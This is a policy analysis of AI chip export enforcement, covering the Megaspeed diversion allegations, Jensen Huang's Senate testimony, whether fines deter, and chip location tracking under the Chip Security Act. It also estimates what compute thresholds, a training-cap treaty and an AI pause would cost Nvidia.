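The seven firms are Megaspeed, its parent company Swiftdata, its subsidiaries in Malaysia and Thailand, and Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company owned by the Chinese technology group Alibaba. BIS acted because of "the significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved" in diversion, according to the rule as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). In the rule, BIS doesn't state that any diversion took place, or which chips reached whom.

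Liang quotes a harsher phrase from the same filing, that the government had determined the firms "to be acting contrary" to American interests. The Bureau of Industry and Security used the same phrase in earlier rules, such as *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (2025), so it is standard wording rather than an additional finding about Megaspeed.

The table lists the main allegations, the replies, and officials' conclusions separately. The Associated Press' *Bessent blames Commerce's Lutnick for not restricting Nvidia chip exports to China* (2026) reports Megaspeed's denial, and Occhino's *Jensen Huang faces Congress after Trump 'made the deal' to restore him* (2026) reports the FBI's view.

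| Subject | Allegation | Reply | Official position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed | It and a subsidiary shipped at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips to China (The Information) | Says there is "no evidence" of such exports | Significant risk of diversion; criminal investigation open, no charges announced by 1 December |
| Apex | Deposits and agreements tied it to Megaspeed's purchases of Nvidia systems (Reuters) | Alibaba says Apex never diverted restricted chips | Significant risk of diversion |
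| Alice Huang | Some US officials suspect cooperation with Chinese intelligence | China denies the allegations | The FBI assesses that US intelligence does not show an officer or asset |

The alleged $7.5 billion is hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's import figure. Megaspeed can't have sent on more chips than it received, so either the import records omit a large part of its purchases or the allegation is too high. Both reports give their totals as minimums, so the first explanation remains possible. A criminal trial would have to settle the question, but a listing doesn't require an answer.

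### The hearing of 3 December

The Senate Banking Committee questioned Jensen Huang in public on 3 December, two days after House members questioned him in private for more than eleven hours. Huang said that computers containing Nvidia's chips were being smuggled into China. He said the smuggling happened after Nvidia had sold its chips to computer makers, and that the final users were "not my customers" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

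Huang also testified that he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them. But the legal standard covers a high probability of diversion as well as a firm belief, so it matters what warning signs Nvidia had before it stopped selling in June 2025. At the time of the hearing, the company was still investigating Megaspeed's affiliates, including some it had learned about from press reports. A Justice Department official said that day that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

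Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chair, asked whether companies could handle such technology "without perpetual oversight", and told Nvidia to preserve all its records. Elizabeth Warren, its senior Democrat, said the main question was how Huang had put profits ahead of national security and "why our government let him do that" (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The committee has authorised a subpoena for Secretary Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December. Ricketts wants to subpoena Nvidia's directors too.

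### Do fines deter?

The main fines on chip-sector companies in recent years are small compared with Nvidia's earnings. Seagate was fined for selling hard disks to Huawei without a licence. Cadence, which makes chip-design software, agreed to plead guilty over sales to a Chinese military university. Applied Materials shipped chipmaking equipment to SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, without the required licence. In the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia had about $86.6 billion left after production costs (74.8 per cent of its $115.8 billion revenue), or nearly $40 million an hour.

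| Company | Penalty | Sales involved | Penalty as a share of sales | Time Nvidia takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate, 2023 | $300 million | $1.1 billion | 27% | 8 hours |
| Cadence, 2025 | about $140 million | $45 million | 310% | 4 hours |
| Applied Materials, 2026 | $252 million | $126 million | 200% | 6 hours |

Nvidia's net profit is lower after operating costs and taxes, but even at half the hourly rate, the company would earn enough to cover the Seagate fine in less than a day.

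This comparison is a little unfair, because fines depend on the size of the offence and Nvidia's would be larger. If, for illustration, a court found that Nvidia had sold all $4.6 billion of Megaspeed's hardware illegally, the maximum civil fine would be $9.2 billion. Nvidia would earn that in about ten days, and it equals a quarter of a per cent of the company's market value in mid-November. Officials could give Nvidia the largest fine in the history of export controls without endangering the stock market or the economy.

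What matters for deterrence is whether breaking the rules pays on average. Take a shipment of chips worth $30 million, on which Nvidia makes about $22.5 million after production costs. The maximum fine is $60 million. A seller who cared only about money would gain from an illegal sale whenever the chance of punishment was below 37.5 per cent:

*22.5 ÷ 60 = 0.375*

At the Seagate rate of 27 per cent of sales, the fine would be about $8 million, and the sale would be profitable even if punishment were certain. BIS could instead base Nvidia's fine on profit. It said that Seagate's penalty was more than twice what the company had earned from the sales. Seagate's margins were far thinner than Nvidia's, so a fine at the same rate could exceed Seagate's profit and still leave Nvidia with a gain.

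That calculation leaves out other buyers. While chips are scarce, Nvidia could sell the same shipment lawfully to someone else, so an illegal sale gains it almost nothing and a small risk of punishment is enough to deter it. In a slump there may be no other buyer, and the illegal sale could gain it the whole $22.5 million. Fines therefore deter least when demand is weak, which is also when officials would be most worried about Nvidia's financial health.

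Executives of large public companies fear prison, lost licences and scandal as well as financial losses. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed within weeks of the government's request for records, long before anyone had threatened a penalty. Small resellers have less to lose, and some can close one company and open another. Seventeen prosecutions are few beside Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips equivalent to at least 290,000 H100s, though nobody knows how much more smuggling there would have been without the prosecutions.

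### ZTE and the penalty nobody could keep

The Chinese telecoms company ZTE pleaded guilty in 2017 to illegal exports to Iran and agreed to pay up to $1.19 billion. BIS suspended a seven-year denial order on condition that ZTE complied with the settlement. In April 2018, BIS found that ZTE had lied about disciplining the employees involved, many of whom had received full bonuses, and put the order into force.

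ZTE depended on American parts and software, including Qualcomm's chips, and within four weeks of the order it announced that its main operations had stopped. Acacia Communications, an American maker of optical parts that got about 30 per cent of its revenue from ZTE, lost more than a third of its market value in a day. On 13 May Trump wrote that "Too many jobs in China" had been lost and promised to help ZTE back into business. BIS lifted the order in July, after less than three months.

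To have the denial order lifted, ZTE paid another $1 billion, put $400 million in escrow, replaced its board and senior managers, and accepted American-chosen compliance monitors for ten years. The Senate tried to restore the order through the annual defence bill, but the final bill left that out. The order worked well as a threat but failed as a lasting punishment. Even after the first fine, a record at the time, ZTE had kept paying bonuses to the employees responsible.

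Trump had diplomatic reasons to rescue ZTE during trade talks with Beijing. If Nvidia faced a denial order, a president would have much stronger domestic reasons to rescue it. Nvidia sends its designs to TSMC in Taiwan, and sending technology abroad counts as an export, so a full denial order would stop it from making new chips as well as from selling them overseas. Its suppliers would lose orders, and American data centres would soon run short of chips. Nvidia's lawyers know this as well as officials do. A suspended denial order, the usual way to enforce a settlement, would therefore be a much weaker threat to Nvidia than it was to Seagate, which accepted one in 2023. Prosecutors had a similar difficulty with large banks after 2008.

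Removing executives would normally get around the problem, but Huang's resignation in November showed how much investors think Nvidia depends on one person. Narrower penalties are more credible. BIS can limit a denial order to certain products or countries, refuse licences for a region where diversion is common, or require an independent monitor as part of a settlement. Losing the Chinese market would be a weak punishment, since Nvidia already excludes it from its forecasts. Losing the right to sell in South-East Asia for a year would hurt more, especially in a slump.

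## Chip tracking: what it needs from the firm

BIS can punish only the diversion it finds, and it has about a dozen officers abroad to look for it. Chip tracking would let it check far more chips, using a registry of who holds each one, inspections of data centres, or remote checks that show roughly where a chip is. The government can set up a registry and send inspectors whether or not Nvidia approves. Remote checks depend on keys and firmware that Nvidia controls, so the government would have to make the company help. At the end of November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require a version of these checks from some of its customers.

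### A registry of chips

Each AI chip has a serial number, which a registry would use to record who holds the chip and where. Nvidia would make the first entry when it sold a chip, and server makers, distributors and cloud companies would report each later sale.

Only Nvidia knows the serial number and first buyer of every genuine chip. It often doesn't know the final user, because most of its chips go to server makers and distributors first, but it has started to ask. According to *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026), neoclouds, the smaller cloud companies that buy GPUs and rent them out, must give Nvidia a list of their customers and each customer's capacity needs before it allocates them any chips.

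Neoclouds accept this because they want more chips than they can get. In a slump they could refuse, or buy from AMD, and Nvidia would see much less of the market just when illegal sales are most profitable. A legal duty to report wouldn't depend on demand.

A registry relies on companies to report accurately. A company that has sent its chips to China can keep reporting that they are in Malaysia, so someone has to check where the chips are.

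### Inspections

An inspector needs permission to enter the data centre and a list of the chips that should be there. Counting all of them is unnecessary, because a random sample will usually expose a large theft:

*chance of finding at least one missing chip = 1 − (1 − share missing)^(number checked)*

If a tenth of the chips are gone, an inspector who looks for 30 chips chosen at random has a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. If only one in a hundred is gone, the inspector needs about 300 checks for a 95 per cent chance. These numbers hardly depend on the size of the data centre, so a small team can check a very large site.

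This works only if the inspector picks the sample and the operator gets little warning. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026), a layperson's reading of the main tracking bill, objects that the bill mentions only "periodic" audits. An operator who knows the date can move chips before the auditors arrive, which is why nuclear inspectors also make visits at short notice.

Serial numbers on labels are weak evidence too, since a label can end up on the wrong machine. Having the chip prove its identity cryptographically is safer. Martin (2026) reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that Nvidia's free monitoring software does this. Inspectors can also compare a site's electricity use with its declared chips. At 1,000 watts a chip, doubled to cover the rest of the building, a site with 10,000 busy chips should draw about 20 megawatts.

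### Timing a signed reply

Location verification checks from a distance that a chip is in the country where it is supposed to be. The most developed method has four steps:

1. A trusted server at a known place, or landmark, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that never leaves it.
3. The chip sends the signed number back.
4. The landmark checks the signature and notes how long the reply took.

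The signature shows which chip replied. Nobody can prepare the answer in advance, because the number is different each time. The delay shows how far away the chip can be, since no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 200 kilometres of optical fibre in a millisecond:

*greatest possible distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2*

If a landmark server in Singapore gets a chip's reply in 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 400 kilometres. It can't be in Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, because the signal would take at least 13 milliseconds each way, or 26 in all.

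A slow reply proves much less than a fast one. A chip in Singapore might take 30 milliseconds to reply because the network is busy, so the landmark repeats the test and keeps the fastest result. Every millisecond the chip takes to sign its reply makes it look 100 kilometres further away. Indirect cable routes also add delay. If a chip is 250 kilometres away and the cable route is 50% longer than the straight line, the reply would take 3.75 milliseconds, plus any time for signing.

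The method also can't always show which country a chip is in, because it measures only distance from a landmark. A circle with a 400-kilometre radius around Singapore includes Kuala Lumpur and part of Sumatra but rules out China. The same circle around Hanoi doesn't, because Hanoi is less than 200 kilometres from the Chinese border. Using more landmarks narrows the area, because the chip has to lie inside every circle.

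The test assumes that the key stays secret, the firmware is sound and the chip is online. A well-funded attacker might break one of these assumptions, though doing so for thousands of chips is much harder than for one. A chip's failure to answer is only a reason to investigate. The test locates the chip but doesn't identify its user, so chips in Malaysia rented by a Chinese company would pass. This is why BIS needed its separate rule on remote access.

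In *Location Verification for AI Chips* (IAPS, 2024), Asher Brass and Onni Aarne preferred timing to satellite positioning because satellite signals are easy to fake and hard to receive indoors. They thought a firmware update could probably add the function to existing chips. Engineers have since demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100, according to Dorsey's Heritage Foundation commentary, *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* relays two sources' claim that Alphabet uses something similar to track its own AI chips. Alphabet owns those chips and wants the check to work, so its experience is weak evidence that the check would work in a smuggler's data centre.

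### What only the designer can supply

| Form of tracking | What only Nvidia can supply | What others can do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Registry | The full list of genuine chips and their first buyers | Server makers, distributors and clouds can report later sales and current holders |
| Inspection | Certificates that show a chip's identity is genuine | Inspectors can count chips, read labels and compare electricity use |
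| Location verification | The chips' certificates, and firmware that signs quickly | Clouds and governments can run landmarks, check signatures and investigate chips that don't answer |

Nvidia issues a certificate for each chip's key, which lets an outsider confirm that a reply came from a real Nvidia chip. The chip runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed, so a government or a cloud company can use the chip's existing signing function but can't add a faster or safer one without Nvidia.

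*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers for the think tank CNAS, similarly found that chips on sale already had much of the necessary technology, but that it needed strengthening against determined attackers. RAND's *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024) explores designs that go well beyond tracking location, including two that only a chip's designer could build in. In one, a chip stops working after a set amount of computation unless it gets a new licence. In the other, it can exchange data quickly only with a fixed group of other chips.

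If Nvidia refused to help, officials could still attach separate tracking devices. In 2025 they reportedly hid trackers in some shipments of AI servers that they thought likely to be diverted. This method works better for investigating particular shipments than for tracking millions of chips.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, with a matching bill from Representatives Bill Huizenga, Bill Foster and others in the House, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*, a copy of the congressional record. By 4 December congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the defence bill but had not released the final text, so the terms could still change.

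The most detailed recent version is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Huizenga offered in June. It would make the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" for exported data-centre AI chips. Commerce could choose between:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site;
- regular statements from an American or other trusted company that it still has control of all its chips;
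- the timed replies described above;
- any other method that shows with "significant confidence" that a chip hasn't gone to a forbidden country.

Commerce could vary its methods by region and company. It might require timed replies from a neocloud in Malaysia but accept a signed statement from Microsoft. It could also keep a record of every exported chip's location and user, and require designers, manufacturers, sellers and shippers to supply the information.

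Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the bill, told the hearing on 3 December that any chip leaving the United States "should be tagged", as Faisal reported. The June text wouldn't require tags, because it would let Commerce rely on audits and statements alone.

The bill has become weaker since 2025. The first two columns below follow Rehman's comparison, and the last follows the June text.

| Term | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
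|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first mechanisms | 180 days | 1 year | 1 year |
| Reporting failed checks to BIS | Required | Required | Optional |
| Stronger mechanisms later | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Commerce may | Commerce may |

Rehman suspected pressure from the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, but offered no evidence beyond the changes themselves. Of the provisions changed, the reporting duty matters most. The Washington Examiner editorial *Pass the Chip Security Act* listed it among the bill's main provisions. Without it, a company could learn that a thousand chips had stopped responding and not tell BIS until asked.

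If the president signs the defence bill in late December, Commerce would have until July 2027 to report to Congress, until September to propose rules and until December to finish them. At the recent rate of growth, the chips exported during that year would have more computing power than all those exported before. The rule would apply to those chips only if someone exported or transferred them again. Stronger mechanisms might not arrive until the end of 2030.

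Commerce could also waive any of the requirements, but only after finding that they unduly burden American competitiveness, conflict with national security, and leave a problem with foreign chips that its other powers haven't solved. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative analysis. A fall in Nvidia's share price wouldn't meet these conditions, but a surge in Huawei's exports might come close. Commerce, which held back blacklistings in 2026, would make the finding itself.

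### From optional software to a condition of supply

In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, optional tracking software for customers to monitor their chips across data centres. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software could show which country chips were in, but wouldn't say whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would make its location-tracking software mandatory for neoclouds outside the United States. Stanciuc's *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (2026) reported that the records feed BIS audits and that a new chief compliance officer will report to both Huang and the board. Nvidia also asked Congress to write the remote-access rules into law. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reported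 that the software estimates location partly from communication delays, which is the principle behind the timing test.

Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs, or about 1 per cent of the roughly ten million AI chips Nvidia had shipped by the end of 2025. The new requirement will raise that share but still leaves out enterprises, and the software can't find chips whose owners never install it. Nvidia's sanction is to stop supplying a neocloud. That is severe while chips are scarce, but it didn't stop Megaspeed from getting more chips through other sellers.

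The announcement also weakened the industry's main technical objection. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Foster, a former particle physicist, said Nvidia representatives had told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". He had nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. A sponsor's memory of a private meeting is weak evidence by itself, but a company that makes customers run location software can hardly claim that such software is infeasible.

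### Back doors, kill switches and Beijing

On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain possible back doors, or hidden ways in for outsiders, in its H20 chip. Washington had agreed a few weeks earlier to let Nvidia sell the H20 to China again. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips. Nvidia replied that its chips had no back doors that would let anyone access or control them remotely.

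Five days later David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, published a post titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." A kill switch would let an outsider turn the chip off. Reber argued that any built-in weakness would eventually serve hackers as well as governments. His example was the Clipper Chip, a 1990s American encryption chip designed to let the government decrypt messages. A researcher soon found a serious flaw in it. Reber accepted features such as locating a lost phone because the user chooses them.

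These objections are much stronger against a kill switch than against a timed reply. A timed reply reveals a chip's identity and its distance from a landmark, but gives nobody access to the data or control of the chip. It adds firmware that could contain mistakes, but so does every other update. Reber's distinction also raises a question about Nvidia's present policy, because a neocloud that has to install Fleet Intelligence to get chips has little choice.

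Nvidia has better reason to worry about what might come later. Reuters reported in 2025 that Foster wanted rules to stop unlicensed chips from starting up, as well as rules on tracking. Once every exported chip reports its location, a government could ask for chips that stop working when they don't report. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a reply to critics, says the bill "explicitly forbids" back doors and kill switches. The June text is weaker. It says only that the bill may not be read as *directing* Commerce to require a kill switch, which doesn't clearly stop Commerce from choosing to require one. The same clause covers location checks that would need physical changes to the chip.

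China's inquiry shows that even a proposal for tracking can give Beijing grounds to attack an American product. It is weak evidence of what a real tracking rule would cost, since no such rule applied to the H20. Nvidia's refusal to build in tracking didn't protect its sales, and Beijing also had reason to discourage imports to make room for domestic chips. The sales at risk in China are now small. Faisal reported that Nvidia made $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips, about 2 per cent of its revenue, and had stopped selling licensed H200s.

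### What tracking would cost

If ten million chips abroad each answered once a day, the landmarks would together time about 116 replies a second, a light load for a few ordinary servers. Most of the cost would come from writing and testing secure firmware, running landmarks in many countries, and investigating chips that fail the check.

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would need ten more employees and $12 million up to 2031. Those employees would write rules, process licences and prepare reports, so the estimate doesn't cover a large corps of inspectors. The office also expected companies to spend less than $214 million a year supplying the information the bill requires. That figure leaves out the security mechanisms themselves, because requirements attached to an export licence don't legally count as a mandate. The total cost of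 tracking could therefore be higher.

Even so, $214 million would be less than 0.05 per cent of Nvidia's annual revenue at its latest quarterly rate. Losing customers could cost much more. If tracking drove away 1 per cent of Nvidia's sales, the company would lose about $4.6 billion a year in revenue, unless it could sell the chips to someone else.

Some buyers would accept tracking in return for easier licences. Richard Rudometkin, sales chief at the server company International Computer Concepts, told Martin that the new rules were "another hurdle" for honest customers in Malaysia, but that his company would use Fleet Intelligence if it helped get those customers approved. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that location checks could let BIS approve more exports without accepting more smuggling. The June text would ask Commerce to consider looser controls for chips that have security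 mechanisms. If Commerce loosened the controls, tracking could increase Nvidia's sales.

None of these costs looks large enough to threaten the economy. Nvidia's shares fell about 5 percentage points more than the index after past export controls, even though those controls cut the company off from whole markets.

### Does the government need Nvidia's consent?

Chip tracking requires Nvidia's cooperation but not its consent. A registry and inspections need the company's records, which Congress or BIS can demand by law. Checking a chip's location by timing its replies needs Nvidia's certificates and, for a robust version, its firmware. No one else can provide that help, but the government can make it a condition of exporting.

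BIS may not need the new act to require location checks. Exporters already need a licence to send most advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore and the other countries in its November rule, and BIS could make the checks a condition of those licences. It imposed a comparable burden in January by making independent laboratory tests a condition of H200 sales to China. Nvidia could refuse only by giving up the sales, which, unlike its sales to China, are included in its forecasts.

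Nvidia's influence comes mostly from what it knows. If its engineers told BIS that secure firmware would take two years, the agency would find it hard to prove that one year was enough. Officials could ask Google, AMD or independent researchers for a second opinion, but they can't see Nvidia's code. The June text adds to this influence by limiting the first mechanisms to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the act becomes law. But technology that Nvidia has already deployed passes that test easily, so each customer it adds to Fleet Intelligence makes it harder for the company to resist the requirement.

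Nvidia's goodwill would make tracking quicker to introduce and probably harder to defeat. But the company kept its own tracking software optional for almost a year after introducing it, and announced the mandatory version the day before Huang was due to appear before Congress.

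## Compute-based safety rules: which ones cost the chip firm sales

A safety rule costs Nvidia sales only if it reduces how many chips customers want or are allowed to buy. The laws passed so far set training-compute thresholds, which reduce neither number. Checks on cloud customers and on how chips are used would cost Nvidia somewhat more, mostly by making small purchases harder. A limit on how many chips anyone may make could remove most of its revenue within a year.

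### Thresholds on AI developers

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers who train a model with more than 10^25 operations. They have to notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, uses a threshold ten times higher, 10^26. Developers above it have to report critical safety incidents to the state, and the largest also have to publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, also uses 10^26.

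These laws don't limit how many chips a developer may buy. An H100 does about 10^15 operations a second, and a large training run might use 35 per cent of that speed. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so a run that reaches the higher threshold needs:

*10^26 ÷ (0.35 × 10^15 × 8,640,000) ≈ 33,000 chips*

At the H100's launch price, that many chips would cost about $1.1 billion, which only a few developers can afford. It is a small order for Nvidia, which sold about as much computing power every day in the last quarter of 2025.

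Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025. They used some of that compute to run finished models for users. If a threshold law delayed one of these companies' models by three months, the company would still have its chips and probably use them for something else. The extra safety tests would also need some chips.

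### What thresholds can and can't do

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, make the case for thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). Training compute costs little to measure, and a developer can estimate it before training starts. It is also hard to avoid a threshold by using less compute, because the same methods then produce a weaker model. A cloud provider can check the figure without seeing the customer's code or data.

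But compute is a poor measure of danger. More compute usually reduces a model's training errors, which usually makes it more capable, and a more capable model can usually do more harm. Each of these links is loose, so some small models are dangerous and some large ones are harmless. Heim and Koessler therefore recommended using compute thresholds only as a first filter, to pick out models for regulators and developers to examine. Apart from a few precautions, they argued, the results of that examination should decide which safety measures a developer has to take. EU law treats online platforms similarly, requiring those with at least 45 million monthly users to assess their risks.

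The filter has been getting less reliable because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slow end of that range, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^25 in about two years. At the fast end, that drop would take about seven months.

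Developers also do more training after the first large run. Heim and Koessler advised counting only that run, because later fine-tuning usually took about 1 per cent as much compute. That advice is harder to defend now that developers use long reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. The EU's law and SB 53 both count later training, but not the compute a finished model uses when it works on a problem for longer to get a better answer. Barnett calls this another way to scale capabilities. A dangerous amount of it might need a large cluster, which a regulator could still find by monitoring data centres.

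For Nvidia, this change makes thresholds cheaper still, because more of its chips do work that the laws don't count.

### Cloud customers and large clusters

OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all their compute from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rents and for how long, so it can work out whether the customer could have passed a compute threshold. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models. The November 2026 rule on data centres that serve Chinese companies forces operators to do some checking, because they can't stay under its limit without knowing who their customers are.

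Rental records don't show whether 33,000 chips spent 100 days training a model or answering users' questions. A customer can also divide its work among several providers, and Google and Meta own data centres. Reports of large clusters cover some of these gaps. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s. Trump revoked it in January 2025.

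Hyperscalers could easily afford such checks. Smaller clouds, which belong to the fastest-growing part of Nvidia's business, would find them more of a burden. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, would go further and limit small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips, so that they rent computing power instead. Nvidia would keep much of this demand, because the clouds would need more chips to serve these customers. But it would depend more on Google and Amazon, which could rent out chips of their own instead of Nvidia's.

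### Checking what chips are doing

Workload verification means checking whether chips are training a new model or running an existing one. It matters for any rule that bans some training but lets people keep using AI. Barnett notes that a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, so training is much easier to police.

One method is for an inspector to allow only slow cables between machines. With current techniques, chips that train a model together exchange far more data than chips that answer separate questions, so the machines can still run models but can't usefully train a large one. Another method is to rerun part of the work. The operator records what each chip did, and the inspector repeats a random sample of the calculations and compares the results. Inspectors can also measure a building's electricity use, heat and network traffic.

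Chips could do some of this themselves. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), Anthony Aguirre proposed that chips report their computation to both the company responsible for them and an international agency. Nvidia would have to write the firmware, as it would for location checks. The MIRI researchers who drafted a treaty on AI training in 2025 thought that monitoring that is secure against a competent government would take two to five years to develop, though weaker versions might be ready in months.

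Requiring checks on every maker's chips would give customers little reason to leave Nvidia. Requiring slower cables would cost it more, because it also sells the fast links that training needs. Sales would suffer most if nobody trusted the checks. Governments might then have to switch the chips off, and few customers would buy more while their existing ones sat idle.

### A treaty that would cap training

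A *compute cap* is a legal limit on the amount of computation or the number of chips. The MIRI draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), is a detailed example. It would bar anyone from building AI that far exceeds human abilities until researchers know how to control it, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and each could veto its decisions. Earlier proposals for a compute cap include *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023).

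The ban would start at 10^24 operations, a hundredth of California's threshold. In the earlier example, about 330 H100s could reach it in 100 days. Runs above 10^22 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors. The table shows what the main provisions would mean for Nvidia.

| Provision | What Nvidia would have to do | Likely effect on its sales |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on training above 10^24 operations | Nothing directly | Developers stop buying chips to train larger models |
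| Groups of more than 16 H100-equivalents only at declared sites | Help governments trace past sales | Companies with a few servers move them or rent instead |
| Tracking of each chip from factory to data centre | Accept monitoring of its suppliers and give 14 days' notice of transfers | Delays |
| Presumption of denial for sales outside the treaty | Stop most sales to non-members | Lost markets, depending on who joins |
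| Controls on research into faster or more efficient AI chips | Submit new designs for review or stop work on them | Customers have less reason to replace working chips |
| Optional limit on yearly chip production | Stay within a quota | Possibly the loss of most revenue |

Nvidia would also gain something, because the treaty would give sales between members a presumption of approval. China would be a member, so this would favour the sales that American export controls now block, though Beijing might still prefer Chinese chips.

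The monitoring methods could include a remote kill switch for chips, which Nvidia's security chief rejected in 2025. The American and Chinese governments would control it jointly. Customers in other countries would have good reason to dislike that but could hardly avoid it if every member's chip makers had to comply.

### What a limit on chips would do to revenue

Scher and colleagues would let the United States and China limit yearly production to the replacement of old chips and "modest expansion". The effect on sales depends on how old the existing chips are, and most are very new. If the total compute of chips sold each year has grown 2.5-fold annually and chips last five years, then chips bought in the past year provide about 60% of the compute now in use, and those bought four to five years ago provide only 1.5%.

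Replacing worn-out chips would therefore take 1.5 units in the first year of the limit, about 4, 10 and 24 in the next three years, and 60 in the fifth. Sales would almost disappear, then recover as the chips from the boom wore out. If the two governments also let the total grow by 10 per cent, chip makers could sell 11.5 units in the first year, about a fifth of the previous year's 60.

Nvidia's data-centre revenue is about $430 billion a year. If it sold a fifth as many chips at the same prices, that would fall to a little over $80 billion. Scarcity would let Nvidia raise its prices, but it would have to charge five times as much per chip to make up the difference. Without a price rise, its $390 billion of supply commitments would be nearly five times that year's data-centre revenue. Unless governments cancelled or paid for some of those contracts, Nvidia could be in serious financial trouble.

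Without this limit, which the treaty doesn't require, Nvidia would lose orders for training but could still sell chips for running existing models. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) found that demand for compute didn't fall after DeepSeek showed that a strong model could be trained cheaply. This is mildly encouraging for Nvidia, although cheaper training is very different from a ban on training.

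But a ban on large training runs gets weaker if the number of chips keeps growing. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, modelled a pause between two countries, one six months behind the other. At the start of the pause, the country behind would need 12 months to catch up if it secretly resumed development. Two years later it would have many more chips and need only 5.7 months, so the other country would have less time to notice and respond. To deter cheating, both would have to spend more on monitoring. In Gan's example this stops being worthwhile after about 19 months, or 32 if monitoring costs half as much. The exact dates depend on assumed costs and on compute doubling every six months, but the ban would still weaken over time if costs were different or compute grew at another rate.

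Chips that pile up during a pause could also speed up development once the pause ends. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) cites a warning about this from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group's plan, *AI 2040*, has the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. The plan might also cover ordinary graphics cards. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a blog post defending the plan, says governments might need tradable quotas or redesigned chips if consumer hardware production seemed likely to reach about twice its present level.

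Nvidia could most easily tolerate a cap on training alone, but that cap would also be the hardest to maintain for long.

### Estimating the cost of a pause

Little work exists on what a pause would do to the economy. The most specific estimate is Bayesian Investor's *Financial Costs of an AI Pause* (2026), a May blog post by an AI shareholder who wanted to know how the shares would fare. The post assumes that a two-year international pause from the start of 2028 cuts spending on training by 90 per cent. In its model, computing prices then fall, so people run existing AI models more.

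| Group of companies | Fall at once | Fall after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Semiconductors | 56% | 50% |
| Hyperscalers | 34% | 24% |
| Leading AI developers | 69% | 64% |
| S&P 500 companies outside AI | 12% | 1% |
| S&P 500 | 28% | 18% |

The S&P 500's fall would reduce the value of shares by about $20 trillion. If households cut their spending by three cents for each dollar lost, they would spend $600 billion a year less, nearly 2 per cent of GDP. That is about a hundred times the effect on spending of the fall in Nvidia's shares after a typical export control.

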